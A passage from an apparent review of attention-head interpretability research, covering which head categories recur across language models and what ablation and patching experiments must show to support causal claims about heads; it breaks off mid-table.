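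One of the universal heads, head 31 in layer 0 of Llama 3.1 8B, attends overwhelmingly to the first token. This conflicts with Xu's timing study, which found no first-token heads in layers 0 and 1 of any model at any time. Xu calls their absence an architectural property, but the inputs may explain the difference. Llama's texts begin with a special marker, which a first-layer head can recognise from its embedding alone. Xu's test texts consist of filler and random tokens, and the embedding of an ordinary token gives such a head much less information for identifying it as the first.

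Bair and colleagues also looked for heads specific to one task, and conclude that larger models concentrate a skill in fewer heads. Their figures only partly support this. From the smallest model to the largest, removing the top five maths heads lowered scores by 23, 41 and 41 points in the Llama family, and by 32, 61 and 23 points in the Qwen family. This comparison also has the fixed-list problem, because five heads are 1% of the heads in Qwen 2.5 3B and 0.3% of those in Qwen 2.5 14B.

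One category seems to disappear in larger models. In Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, removing a single head reduced accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge tests to chance but left scores on general language tests intact. Bair and colleagues found no such head in Llama 3.1 8B.

### Newer designs and larger models

All six of these models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads in a layer share keys and values but have separate queries. Heads for the same task sometimes fell in the same group. Universal heads in the same layer do too, since heads 29 and 31 both belong to the last of the eight groups in each layer of the Llama models. Because of this sharing, a group might be a better unit to classify than a head in these models. None of these studies trained the same model with and without grouped-query attention, so its effect on head categories is unknown.

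Multi-head latent attention compresses the keys and values of a whole layer into one short vector. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) labelled the 192 heads in a small model that uses this design. It found previous-token heads in layers 1 to 5 and all five induction heads in layer 12, whereas GPT-2 small has induction heads in seven layers. The paper suggests that the shared vector forces induction heads into one layer. Five heads in one small model are weak evidence for that, but both categories did carry over to this design.

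Head categories recur most exactly when weights are copied. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) studies models that grow during training by duplicating blocks of layers. In one model, strong induction heads have the same head number in layers a multiple of four apart, because most of these heads began as copies of early induction heads. Function-vector heads, whose output can carry a demonstrated task into another prompt, recur in the same way.

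Above 10 billion parameters, the best evidence concerns first-token heads. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that about 80% of heads in Llama 3.1 405B give the first token more than 30% of their attention on average. They argue that repeated mixing makes the tokens' vectors too similar and that attending to the first token slows this down, so larger models and longer training texts should produce more first-token heads. The figure for OLMo 1B was 81%, but Xu's threshold was only about 11% of a head's attention, so the similar figures don't show that size makes no difference.

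Researchers have studied the other categories less in large models. Pinier and colleagues took their novelty and repetition profiles from Llama-3.1-70B and found matches in all their models. The 2022 study by Olsson and colleagues followed induction heads in models of up to 13 billion parameters, but no study in this section uses the small-model thresholds to count previous-token or induction heads in models above 10 billion. Larger mixture-of-experts models have also been studied less. OLMoE has all the standard categories, but the survey by Maiorca and colleagues reports only depth profiles for the larger models.

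### Which categories recur

| Category | Found in | Largest model of known size |
|---|---|---|
| First-token | GPT-2 design, Pythia, OLMo, OLMoE, Llama | 405B |
| Induction | GPT-2, Pythia, OLMo, OLMoE, Claude and others | 13B |
| Previous-token | GPT-2, Pythia, OLMo, OLMoE | 7B |
| Three logic roles | Qwen3, Llama, Mistral | 14B |
| Universal | Llama, and more weakly Qwen 2.5 | 14B |
| Name mover | GPT-2, Pythia | 2.8B |
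| Bloom filter | GPT-2 small | 124M |
| Nested squares in attention patterns | StarCoder2 | 15B |

The first three categories appear in model families trained by different groups on different data, although the number of heads and their depths vary. The last two have so far been found in one family each. Balogh's test for Bloom filter heads needs little computation, so it would be easy to run on other families.

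## What must an intervention show to establish a causal role?

Interventions such as ablation can establish what attention heads do, which finding the same kinds of head in many models does not. But the results of an intervention depend on what replaces a head's output and on how the rest of the model responds.

### What to put in place of a head's output

Suppose a head writes along only one direction. It writes 6 when a text contains a repeated word and 4 when it doesn't, and both kinds of text are equally common. The table shows what the usual interventions do on a text with a repeat:

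| Method | Replacement | New value | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zeros | 0 | −6 |
| Mean ablation | The head's average output over a reference set of texts | 5 | −1 |
| Resample ablation | The head's output on a randomly chosen text | 6 or 4 | 0 or −2 |
| Activation patching | The head's output on a deliberately chosen text, here one without the repeat | 4 | −2 |

Only the difference between 6 and 4 carries information about repeats. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean and resample ablation delete information that varies across the reference texts and keep whatever is constant. Zero ablation also removes the constant part, which later components may rely on. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a model. But the mean isn't always a natural value either,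 since this head never outputs its mean of 5. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) considers using the constant that does the least damage to the model's predictions.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put these methods on one scale. If a component writes $a$ on one text and $a'$ on its partner, with midpoint $m$ and difference $\Delta = a' - a$, then replacing its output with $v$ gives a dose of

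$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

The dose is 1 for the normal output and −1 for the partner's. In the example, mean ablation has a dose of 0. Zero ablation has a dose of −5, which is far beyond anything the head would output on a text without a repeat. The dose also varies between texts. If the head's outputs on another pair were 5.1 and 4.9, zero ablation would have a dose of −50.

The choice of ablation method can determine whether an effect appears. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found a small advantage for circuits tested on words of the same frequency as those used to find them. It was statistically significant in every model with resample ablation and in none with mean ablation, and it vanished with zero ablation. The paper concludes that the advantage came from the resampled outputs and not from specialised circuits. However, zeroing individual connections left the larger models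 with an accuracy of 0.5% or less, so that test could hardly have detected an advantage in them.

### Patching in two directions

Researchers can patch a head's output in either direction between runs on an original text and an altered one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the two directions noising and denoising. Noising puts the output from the altered text into the original run, to test whether the head's output is necessary for the behaviour. Denoising puts the output from the original text into the altered run, to test whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

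Changing the first "red" in "Then red fox and red" to "blue" gives an altered text for testing the previous-token head at "fox". Noising this head removes the record that "red" came before "fox", so the induction head finds no match. Denoising it puts the record back and should restore the prediction of "fox". If the altered text is instead "Then blue fox and grey", the head's role in the original text is the same, but denoising it isn't enough because the final token no longer matches "red".

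Redundant heads produce the opposite problem. If either of two heads can produce the behaviour alone, noising one has no effect, while denoising either one restores the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore warn against treating noising and denoising as symmetric.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, compared denoising with noising on the name-prediction task in GPT-2 small. Denoising head 9 in layer 9, a name mover, raised the margin between the right and wrong names by 2.58 logits (a logit is a token's score before the softmax), while noising it lowered the margin by only 0.29. The results differ because the head's effect depends on what the other components are doing.

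The agreement between the two directions also depended on the altered texts. When these texts only swapped the two names, the two directions gave similar rankings of the heads, with a correlation of 0.92. When they used three different names, so that no name was repeated, the correlation fell to 0.51, and in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that patching only part of an activation can change the output through a pathway that is normally dormant, so a successful patch of this kind may not reveal how the model handles the original text.

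### Backup heads and self-repair

Other heads can also compensate for the one that a researcher removes. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) found that after the name movers in GPT-2 small were ablated, other heads, which it called backup name movers, took over much of their function. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found similar compensation between whole attention layers, even in models trained without dropout, an obvious possible cause of such backups. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation in that study at about 70%.

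Removing a head can hide its role if another head compensates. Suppose heads A and B both raise the margin for the right name, and everything else contributes 0.5. Normally A contributes 2.0 and B contributes 0.2, but without A, B contributes 1.6. Removing A therefore lowers the margin by only 0.6, from 2.7 to 2.1, even though A normally contributes 2.0.

| Heads removed | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
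| None | 2.7 | |
| A | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| B | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 2.2 |

Ablating heads A and B separately lowers the margin by amounts that add up to 0.8, but ablating them together lowers it by 2.2. B seems nearly irrelevant on its own, yet removing it once A is gone lowers the margin by 1.6. A third head with a steady contribution of 0.7 and no backup would rank above both if heads were ablated one at a time.

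In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in GPT-2 small. Removing the three main name movers reduced the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they also held the backups at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response had been limiting the drop.

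They used this to search for backup heads, ablating each candidate once with the name movers in place and once without them, then ranking the candidates by how much the effect of ablation grew. For B in the example, the growth is 1.4. The ranking separated the known backups from other heads with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that examined only the intact model scored 0.67. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the score was 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are missing.

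The method requires knowing the main heads in advance, and it may be less accurate elsewhere. In twelve further tests on name movers and three other kinds of head, the ranking's correlation with measured repair averaged only 0.12.

Some self-repair involves no backup head. Before the final prediction, the model divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ that is proportional to its length. Removing a head's output often shortens the stream, which amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, show that if nothing else responds, the correct token's logit changes by

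$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

$S'$ is the factor after ablation, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. The direct effect is what the head's output adds to the logit without passing through later components. Suppose the logit is 15, the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$, so normalisation alone offsets more than half of the loss.

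The type of ablation also affects how often normalisation amplifies the rest of the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda tested this for one last-layer head in Pythia 160M, using the tokens where its direct effect was largest. Normalisation amplified the rest of the stream on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. They estimate that normalisation may account for 30% of self-repair, but Ahmad and colleagues found at most 4.5% in their experiments. Rushing and Nanda also found self-repair in several model families on ordinary text, though it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, the model did better without the head.

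The term "backup" suggests a head that waits for another to fail. Ahmad and colleagues argue that such components respond to the other head's signal all the time. They varied the dose $\lambda$ of an earlier component and measured how much a later one contributed to the right answer:

$$E(\lambda) = c + \gamma\lambda$$

With intercept $c = 0.3$ and slope $\gamma = -0.5$, the later component lowers the margin by 0.2 in the intact model and raises it by 0.8 when the earlier signal is reversed. In an ablation study, this would look like a rescue, although the component followed the same rule in both cases. In four models that judged statements true or false, 68 of 81 components had a reliable slope, and 52 of these slopes were negative. In the name-prediction circuit, seven of the ten testable heads followed the rule, all with negative slopes. These results are good evidence, at least in these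 two narrow tasks, that such components don't become active only after a failure.

Some of the listed backups don't behave like backups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four that most resemble name movers had about the same effect with or without the name movers. Another, head 2 in layer 11, lowered the margin by 0.36 in the intact model and raised it by 0.24 without the name movers.

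Patching a larger group of heads can have a smaller effect. Patching all 144 heads of GPT-2 small reduced the margin by 3.68, while patching only the 26 heads in the circuit reduced it by 4.75. The other 118 heads increased the margin when the circuit was intact but shifted the output towards the wrong name when the circuit was patched.

### Removing the right thing

An ablation can also fail because of a coding mistake. In GPT-2 small, each of a layer's 12 heads produces 64 numbers per position. The output projection, which combines all the heads' $W_O$ matrices, turns each head's 64 numbers into 768 and adds the results across heads. To remove a head, the code has to zero its 64 numbers before this step. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found an existing program that zeroed 64 of the 768 numbers after the heads had been added together.

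Suppose two heads write (1, 2) and (3, −1), for a total of (4, 1). Removing the first head leaves (3, −1). Zeroing the first coordinate of the total removes only the first coordinate of each head's output, leaving (0, 1).

Huang compared the two methods on a copying task, in which GPT-2 small is given four words, then the first three again, and has to produce the fourth. The heads' effects under the two methods had a correlation of 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. It is unclear how many published studies contain this mistake, but it is easy to make, and the resulting list of "important" heads can still look plausible.

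Accuracy was a poor measure of damage in these tests. The model got 99.5% of the copying examples right, so intervening on a head could lower the model's confidence considerably without changing many answers. On an arithmetic task used for comparison, it got none right, so accuracy couldn't fall further. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the correct answer, which can change in both cases.

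### Controls for importance and specificity

Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on half of the copying examples and measured them on the other half, because the largest effects in a sample are partly due to chance. Zeroing one of these heads reduced the log-probability by an average of 0.412 nats. The average was 0.029 for 1,000 random sets of five heads and 0.051 for 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers as the chosen heads. No set had an average as large as that of the chosen heads. The layer comparison matters because four of the five chosen heads were in the first two layers, where removing a head may disrupt everything that follows.

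Those controls establish that the heads matter for copying, but not whether they matter more for copying than for other tasks. To test that, Huang subtracted the heads' effect on arithmetic from their effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats, compared with 0.011 for random heads ($p = 0.078$). With 500 examples per task instead of 200, it fell to 0.056 ($p = 0.274$). In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, the corresponding heads were clearly more important for copying than for arithmetic ($p = 0.001$). The test can therefore detect specificity, but the five heads in GPT-2 small didn't reliably show it.

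Only one of those five is in the layers where Balogh found induction heads. Yet in Wang's test, removing the model's five strongest induction heads together eliminated most of its copying gain. Huang's method measures heads one at a time, so redundancy probably explains part of this difference.

Patching experiments need their own controls. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses two. The first patches the same heads from a text that follows the same rule but contains different words, to see how much of the effect depends on the words. The second patches the same number of randomly chosen heads outside the circuit. The researchers credit the circuit with the effect only if the intended patch works better than both controls.

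### When a head's output doesn't transfer

A head might not carry the computation the model has to perform, even if it passes all these tests, its output contains readable information about the task, and restoring that output repairs the damage from ablation. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested whether heads carry the computation by moving their outputs into prompts that asked for a different one.

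The clearest case is time arithmetic in Qwen2.5-7B, with questions such as what time it is three hours after four o'clock:

1. **Necessity:** ablating five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats. The largest drop on any other kind of question was 0.486.
2. **Decodability:** a simple classifier could identify the kind of question from the outputs of selected heads. In Qwen, it was right 77–91% of the time.
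3. **Same-prompt repair:** the leading head was head 0 in layer 0. Restoring its original output in the second half of the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from ablating it, while restoring it during the answer repaired 6%.
4. **Cross-prompt transfer:** Quirke took this head's output from a question about adding hours and inserted it into one about subtracting them. The log-probability of the first question's answer rose by 1.209. But it rose by 1.338 in a control where both questions asked for the same computation.

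In the fourth result, the head evidently moved something about the first prompt that was more general than addition. Without the control, this would look like a successful transfer of addition. In other cases, the transfer had almost no effect. For example, a head that Mistral-7B needed for questions about dates passed the repair test completely, but moving its output changed the log-probability by only 0.001.

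The second test was particularly weak. Random heads from the same layers separated the kinds of question at least as well as the selected heads did, so being able to read information from a head is not a reason to single it out.

None of the heads tested for transfer passed, but the study covered only three models and five kinds of question, with 25 questions of each kind, and ran the full transfer test on about 8 of the 15 combinations. The test may also have been unable to detect a successful transfer. As a check, Quirke inserted a function vector, an internal vector that represents a task, into prompts that left the task unclear. This raised Qwen's success rate from 27% to 80%. The same vector had no effect when the prompt specified the opposite task. In a small model trained for the purpose, overriding the instruction worked in only one of three training runs.

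A head can have a causal role even if its output doesn't transfer to other contexts. For example, a previous-token head can be essential to induction without containing any instruction to perform it. The fourth test is necessary only for the stronger claim that a head's output specifies a computation that works in other contexts.

### Sorting heads by their effect on a task

Researchers can classify heads directly by their causal effect, without first naming a behaviour to test. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) multiply each head's output by a gate $g$ between 0 and 1, just before the output projection. They freeze the model's weights and adjust only the gates, so that the model predicts the right text for a task as well as possible. Useful heads should end up with gates near 1 and harmful heads near 0.

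A head that makes no difference could end up anywhere, so the researchers add a second term to the quantity they minimise:

$$-\sum \log P(\text{correct text}) \;-\; \lambda \sum_h \ln\frac{g_h}{1 - g_h}$$

(They clip the second term to keep it small. This $\lambda$ is unrelated to the dose.) After a first fit with $\lambda = 0$, they continue from the same gates in two separate fits. A positive $\lambda$ pushes the gates towards 1 and gives $G^+$, and a negative $\lambda$ pushes them towards 0 and gives $G^-$. A useful head keeps a high gate despite pressure to remove it, a harmful head keeps a low gate despite pressure to retain it, and an irrelevant head follows the pressure both times. The scores for three invented heads would be:

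| $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Facilitating: $G^-$ | Interfering: $1 - G^+$ | Irrelevant: $G^+(1 - G^-)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.95 | **0.95** | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | **0.95** | 0.05 |
| 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 | **0.93** |

Nam and colleagues applied this to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, fitting the gates ten times for each task. On average, 53% of heads had a facilitation score of at least 0.5 for maths, compared with 26% for grammar and 27% for common-sense questions. Switching off high-scoring heads changed performance in the expected direction, but this was a fairly easy test because they ran it in the gated model that had produced the scores. Better evidence is that heads that patching had independently linked to function vectors or abstract rules also had much higher facilitation scores than other heads.

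The same head often got a different label when the researchers repeated the fit. The table shows the share of heads in Llama 3.1 8B with a facilitation score of at least 0.5:

| Task | In all ten fits | In at least one fit |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 1.4% | 68.5% |
| Common sense | 18.7% | 60.3% |
| Maths | 25.3% | 75.0% |

Redundancy would produce this pattern. If either head A or head B is enough for a task, the fit that removes heads can keep A in one run and B in another. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several sets of heads, each sufficient for a task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active.

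"Facilitating" therefore describes a head's effect on a particular task, given a particular set of other heads. Some heads can matter when a task is presented through written instructions but not when it is presented through examples. The researchers fitted gates that preserved a model's ability to learn word tasks from examples while disabling its ability to follow written instructions for them. On a task not used in the fitting, turning singular nouns into plurals, accuracy fell from 98% to 92% with examples and from 98% to zero with instructions.

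### Checks for a causal claim

- Does the code remove the head's output before the output projection, leaving the other heads in the layer unchanged?
- Does the effect persist with more than one kind of replacement?
- Can the measure still move in both directions, as log-probability can when accuracy is near 0% or 100%?
- Did the researchers choose the heads on one set of texts and test them on another?
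- Is the effect larger than for many random sets with the same number of heads in each layer?
- Is it larger on the target task than on other tasks?
- If removing a head does little, what happens when its likely backups are removed too?
- If the claim is that a head carries a computation, does its output change the answer to a different prompt more than matched controls do?

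## Does a head's category predict its causal role?

A head's category could predict whether removing such heads does unusual damage, which task suffers, and how the heads contribute to that task. One of these predictions can hold without the others. For example, removing the five strongest induction heads from GPT-2 small eliminated 61% of its copying gain, so the induction label correctly predicts that these heads matter for copying. This result doesn't show that they matter for learning a new task from examples.

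### Ablating heads that focus together

Xu tested groups of heads that tend to focus on the same texts. In each of five tests, Xu picked one promising community, zeroed its heads, and did the same to five random sets of equal size. The z-score is the difference between the community's effect and the average random effect, divided by the standard deviation of the random effects:

| Model and text | Heads | Change in loss: community | Change in loss: random sets | z-score |
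|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, synthetic | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 ± 0.69 | 1.8 |
| Pythia 1B, synthetic | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 ± 0.60 | 2.1 |
| OLMo 1B, natural | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 ± 0.04 | 36.4 |
| Pythia 1B, natural | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 ± 0.15 | 2.0 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B, natural | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 ± 0.11 | −5.6 |

The z-score is as high as 36 because the five random sets all had nearly the same effect, not because the community's effect was enormous. The community raised the loss by 1.56 nats more than the random sets did, compared with 1.25 nats in the same model's synthetic test. Xu divided by a standard deviation of 0.043 instead of 0.69, which would have given a z-score of 2.3. Xu makes the same point about the quiet controls.

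The random controls may also have done little damage because of how they were chosen. In the synthetic tests, Xu drew them from the community's own layers, but the natural-text tests seem to follow the general procedure, which draws them from the whole model. The ten heads in OLMo are all in the first two layers, so the test doesn't establish that they matter more than other heads in those layers. With only five controls, a community with no special role would also still do more damage than all of them about one time in six.

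Xu recommends relying mainly on the logit of the correct token, which fell by 3.00 in the natural-text test on Pythia. This gives a z-score of −52.5, although the loss rose by only 0.05. Xu suggests that later layers partly rebuild what the community wrote. However, the two measures are linked by

$$\text{loss} = \ln \sum_k e^{z_k} - z_{\text{correct}}$$

where $z_k$ is the logit of token $k$. If the correct token's logit fell by 3.00 and the loss rose by 0.05, the first term must have fallen by 2.95. Most of the drop was therefore shared with competing tokens, and lowering every logit equally doesn't change any prediction. The fall in accuracy from 27.9% to 21.1% is better evidence that the nine heads matter.

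The four communities in the dense models passed to different degrees. On synthetic text, removing OLMo's five heads did slightly more damage than removing all 16 heads in their layer. But OLMo got only 1% of these examples right before any heads were removed, so the test provides little evidence about how it performs induction. Pythia's 25 heads passed weakly. They make up 45% of the heads in their seven layers, and removing them did 72% of the damage caused by removing every head in those layers.

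The OLMoE community failed because removing it improved the loss. Xu found it in texts that the model routes through similar experts. The loss fell by 0.65 nats on those texts and by 1.25 on the others, while accuracy changed by less than two percentage points on either set. The ablation may mainly have made the model less confident in its wrong answers. The clustering found heads with an unusually large influence on the output, but it didn't predict whether that influence would be useful.

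### Importance and attention patterns during training

Xu also took heads that had a particular label at the end of training and ablated them in earlier versions of the same model. In this table, an attention ratio of 30 is the threshold for the label, and a negative z-score means that accuracy fell more than it did with random heads:

| Model | Final label | Training tokens | Attention ratio | Accuracy z-score |
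|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | First-token | 0.5 billion | 1.0 | +0.9 |
| Pythia 1B | First-token | 2 billion | 3.1 | −1.9 |
| Pythia 1B | First-token | 6 billion | 8.7 | −8.0 |
| OLMo 1B | First-token | 2 billion | 0.6 | −6.1 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | First-token | 20 billion | 4.6 | −8.4 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | First-token | 838 billion | 187 | −5.8 |
| Pythia 1B | Previous-token | 1 billion | 74 | +1.4 |

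The heads that later became first-token heads mattered well before they attended to the first token. In OLMo, they already mattered when they gave that token less attention than an even spread would. In OLMoE, the ratio of their first-token attention to an even spread rose from 30 to 187 between 419 and 838 billion tokens, but the damage from ablating them hardly changed.

Xu describes this as function appearing before form, which goes further than the data. The table shows that these heads were useful early on, but they may have been doing a different job then, since Xu's timing study found induction heads that later turned into first-token heads. The table also doesn't give the number of heads ablated, which matters because first-token heads eventually make up 58–81% of the heads in these models. If Xu ablated all of them, there was no equally large set of other heads to use as a control.

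By contrast, after 1 billion tokens of training, the previous-token heads in Pythia had a clear attention pattern and varied outputs, yet ablating them reduced the loss. This is perhaps because nothing was using their output yet. Induction heads in Pythia models appear at around 2 billion tokens, and until then a record of the previous token may have little value. Xu tested previous-token heads only at this point, so the data don't show when they start to matter.

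### Novelty heads and repetition heads

Pinier and colleagues tested whether the heads that most resemble human brain activity are also the ones a model needs. People and language models completed the same eight kinds of pattern, such as AAABAAA, with the models seeing three solved examples first. The researchers gave every head three scores:

- **Brain score:** how well the distances between its outputs for the eight patterns matched the distances between electrical signals from the front of the scalp.
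- **Concept score:** how similar its outputs were for items with the same pattern, across different words, symbols and answer formats.
- **Patching score:** how much its average output raised the probability of the right answer when inserted into prompts whose patterns had been scrambled. The highest-scoring heads were the study's function-vector heads.

Brain scores were almost unrelated to patching scores, with an average correlation of 0.017 across 17 models.

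The novelty and repetition profiles came from clustering the 20 heads in Llama-3.1-70B with the highest brain scores. Nine of these heads attended more to the element that appears only once, and seven attended more to repeated elements. The average attention of each group became a template for ranking heads in every model.

The novelty profile appears in all 17 models and the repetition profile in 13, but neither is specific to brain-like heads. Novelty heads made up 44% of the top 20 and 47% of all heads, while repetition heads made up 23% of the top 20 and 18% of all heads.

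The researchers then zeroed heads in order of each score and compared the fall in accuracy with the fall from removing the same number of random heads. The table shows the largest average difference for each ranking:

| Heads removed in order of | Largest extra loss, in percentage points | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Patching score (function-vector heads) | 42.6 | 12.5% |
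| Concept score | 20.7 | 19.5% |
| Brain score | 12.8 | 24.5% |
| Match to repetition profile | 11.2 | 15.5% |
| Match to novelty profile | 0.3 or less | |

With 30% of heads removed, models missing novelty heads scored 14 points higher than models missing random heads. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing 800 novelty heads lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads typically lowered it below 50%. Removing 125 function-vector heads lowered it below 25%.

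So a profile can recur in every model without identifying heads that the task needs. Earlier retraining experiments gave weak evidence that the heads that recur least reliably may matter more. The comparison with function-vector heads is somewhat uneven because the patching score already measures an effect on the right answer. However, the researchers calculated that score on open-ended questions and ran the ablations on multiple-choice ones, so the ranking had to carry over to a different format.

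A bigger problem is that the random sets weren't matched by layer. In Llama-3.1-70B, 800 random heads would include about 20 from the first two layers, where Bair and colleagues, studying smaller Llama models, found single heads that many tasks depend on. A set of top-ranked heads that happened to include none of these would look harmless by comparison.

A follow-up experiment in the same model suggests that depth does matter:

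| Heads removed | Fall in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 130 repetition heads | 5.5 |
| 130 novelty heads from similar layers | 15 |
| 25 random heads of neither type, from similar layers | 3.8 |

Here the novelty heads did nearly three times as much damage as the repetition heads, reversing the main result. The 25 random heads also reduced the log-probability of the right answer by 0.090 nats, compared with 0.059 for all 130 repetition heads. Repetition heads may therefore look important in the main experiment largely because of the layers they are in. Depth is much less likely to explain the function-vector result, because so few heads did so much damage.

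The researchers also tested whether novelty heads were specialised for something else, using eight tasks in Llama-3.1-70B that included retrieving a fact, continuing prose and working out what a pronoun refers to. On seven tasks, removing novelty heads did less damage than removing a typical random set of heads. On continuing prose, the damage was within the range for random sets. This makes a hidden specialism less likely, although other heads may compensate when novelty heads are removed.

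The profiles were also a poor guide to mechanism. After the researchers removed 130 repetition heads, a classifier could still identify the abstract pattern from later heads' outputs every time. Repetition heads had seemed a possible source of the pattern's representation because they tended to have high concept scores and were in similar layers to the heads that represent it.

In all 17 models, novelty heads attended to the same elements as people did. In five of the eight patterns, the element that appears once is also the correct answer, so these heads often attend directly to the answer. Function-vector heads favour the same element in those patterns. Knowing where a head attends is therefore not enough to determine whether the model uses the information the head reads there.

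### Induction heads and few-shot learning

Whether induction heads matter for in-context learning depends on what the term means. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Many other researchers mean few-shot learning, where the model solves a task after seeing several solved examples in the prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads and function-vector heads on both measures in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

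They scored induction by attention on repeated random tokens. For function vectors, they took prompts with ten examples, shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task, and replaced one head's output with its average $\bar{a}$ over correct prompts. The score is the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer $y$:

$$S_{\text{FV}} = P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt, output} = \bar{a}) - P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt})$$

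The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score didn't overlap at all in seven models, and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. But the scores were related, since in most models a typical function-vector head ranked above 90–95% of all heads on induction, and the reverse was also true.

Ablating one category of heads can be misleading when some of those heads also belong to another. Removing the top induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did, but some of those induction heads also had high function-vector scores. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the test while keeping the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then reduced accuracy only about as much as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still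 reduced accuracy substantially. In the smallest model, removing either kind reduced accuracy by about the same amount.

The other measure, how much better a model predicts later tokens than earlier ones, gave a different result. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this advantage more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference between the two effects shrank in larger models. So the induction label does predict a causal role, but mainly in using earlier text to predict later text.

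The few-shot comparison favours function-vector heads to some extent, because their score already measures an effect on few-shot prompts. Keeping the top function-vector heads in place also limits the induction group to heads that had shown little of this effect. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this circularity by scoring heads on 26 tasks and testing them on 19 others. Their results are good evidence that strong induction attention alone doesn't make a head important for few-shot learning in larger models.

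Many of the function-vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training. In the Pythia models, induction scores rose at around step 1,000, and function-vector scores at around step 16,000. In some heads, the induction score then fell as the function-vector score rose. Yin and Steinhardt never saw a head change in the other direction. They suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the function-vector mechanism, but they didn't test whether preventing induction heads from forming would also prevent function-vector heads.

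Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried to strengthen induction directly. They trained models with 130 million to 1 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with repeated sequences of 20 random tokens, keeping total computation fixed. This increased induction activity but barely changed few-shot scores. In the 1-billion-parameter models, the best average on standard benchmarks was 24.3 with the added sequences and 24.2 without them. On simpler tasks such as capitalising a word, the model trained only on ordinary text did best.

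However, removing the strongest induction heads reduced few-shot performance more than removing random heads did, especially in models trained only on ordinary text. This needn't contradict Yin and Steinhardt, because Sabry and Belz didn't separate out the heads that also had high function-vector scores, and their models were fairly small. The result also shows that a model with more induction activity doesn't necessarily depend on it more. The added sequences seem to have spread induction over more heads, making each one easier to replace.

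### Function-vector heads with opposite effects

Even a category based on causal effects can combine heads that do opposite things. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Han-yu Wang (2026, not the Wang who made the communication map) found this in three Pythia models. Each prompt showed four labelled pairs of digits and asked for the label of a fifth. In one version, the label was A if the digits added up to more than 7, and B otherwise.

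Wang first looked for heads whose outputs depended on the labels in the examples, then intervened on each head to identify "writers", which supported the right answer, and "cancellers", which opposed it. Zeroing the cancellers on new prompts raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and task. Zeroing the writers lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 23.4 points.

In the smallest model, the writers and cancellers had almost equal and opposite effects on one task. Removing the writers reduced the model's preference for the right label by 0.25 nats, removing the cancellers increased it by 0.29 nats, and removing both left it unchanged. Someone who ablated only the whole group might have concluded that none of these heads mattered.

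The roles also depended on the task. One group of cancellers supported the right answer when the model had to give antonyms, but still opposed it when naming capitals. But these models were not very good at the digit tasks. In the example with the largest gain, accuracy rose from 54.6% to 61.4%, when guessing would give about 50%. A useful next step would be to check whether cancellers are as common in models that have clearly learned the task.

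*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* provides more direct evidence about mechanism. It extracted function vectors from Gemma 2-2B for two abstract patterns, ABA and ABB, and added them to prompts that contained no examples. It then repeated this while ablating one of two groups: seven heads that continue abstract patterns, or nine that help turn the pattern into a specific answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

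| Condition | ABA | ABB |
|---|---|---|
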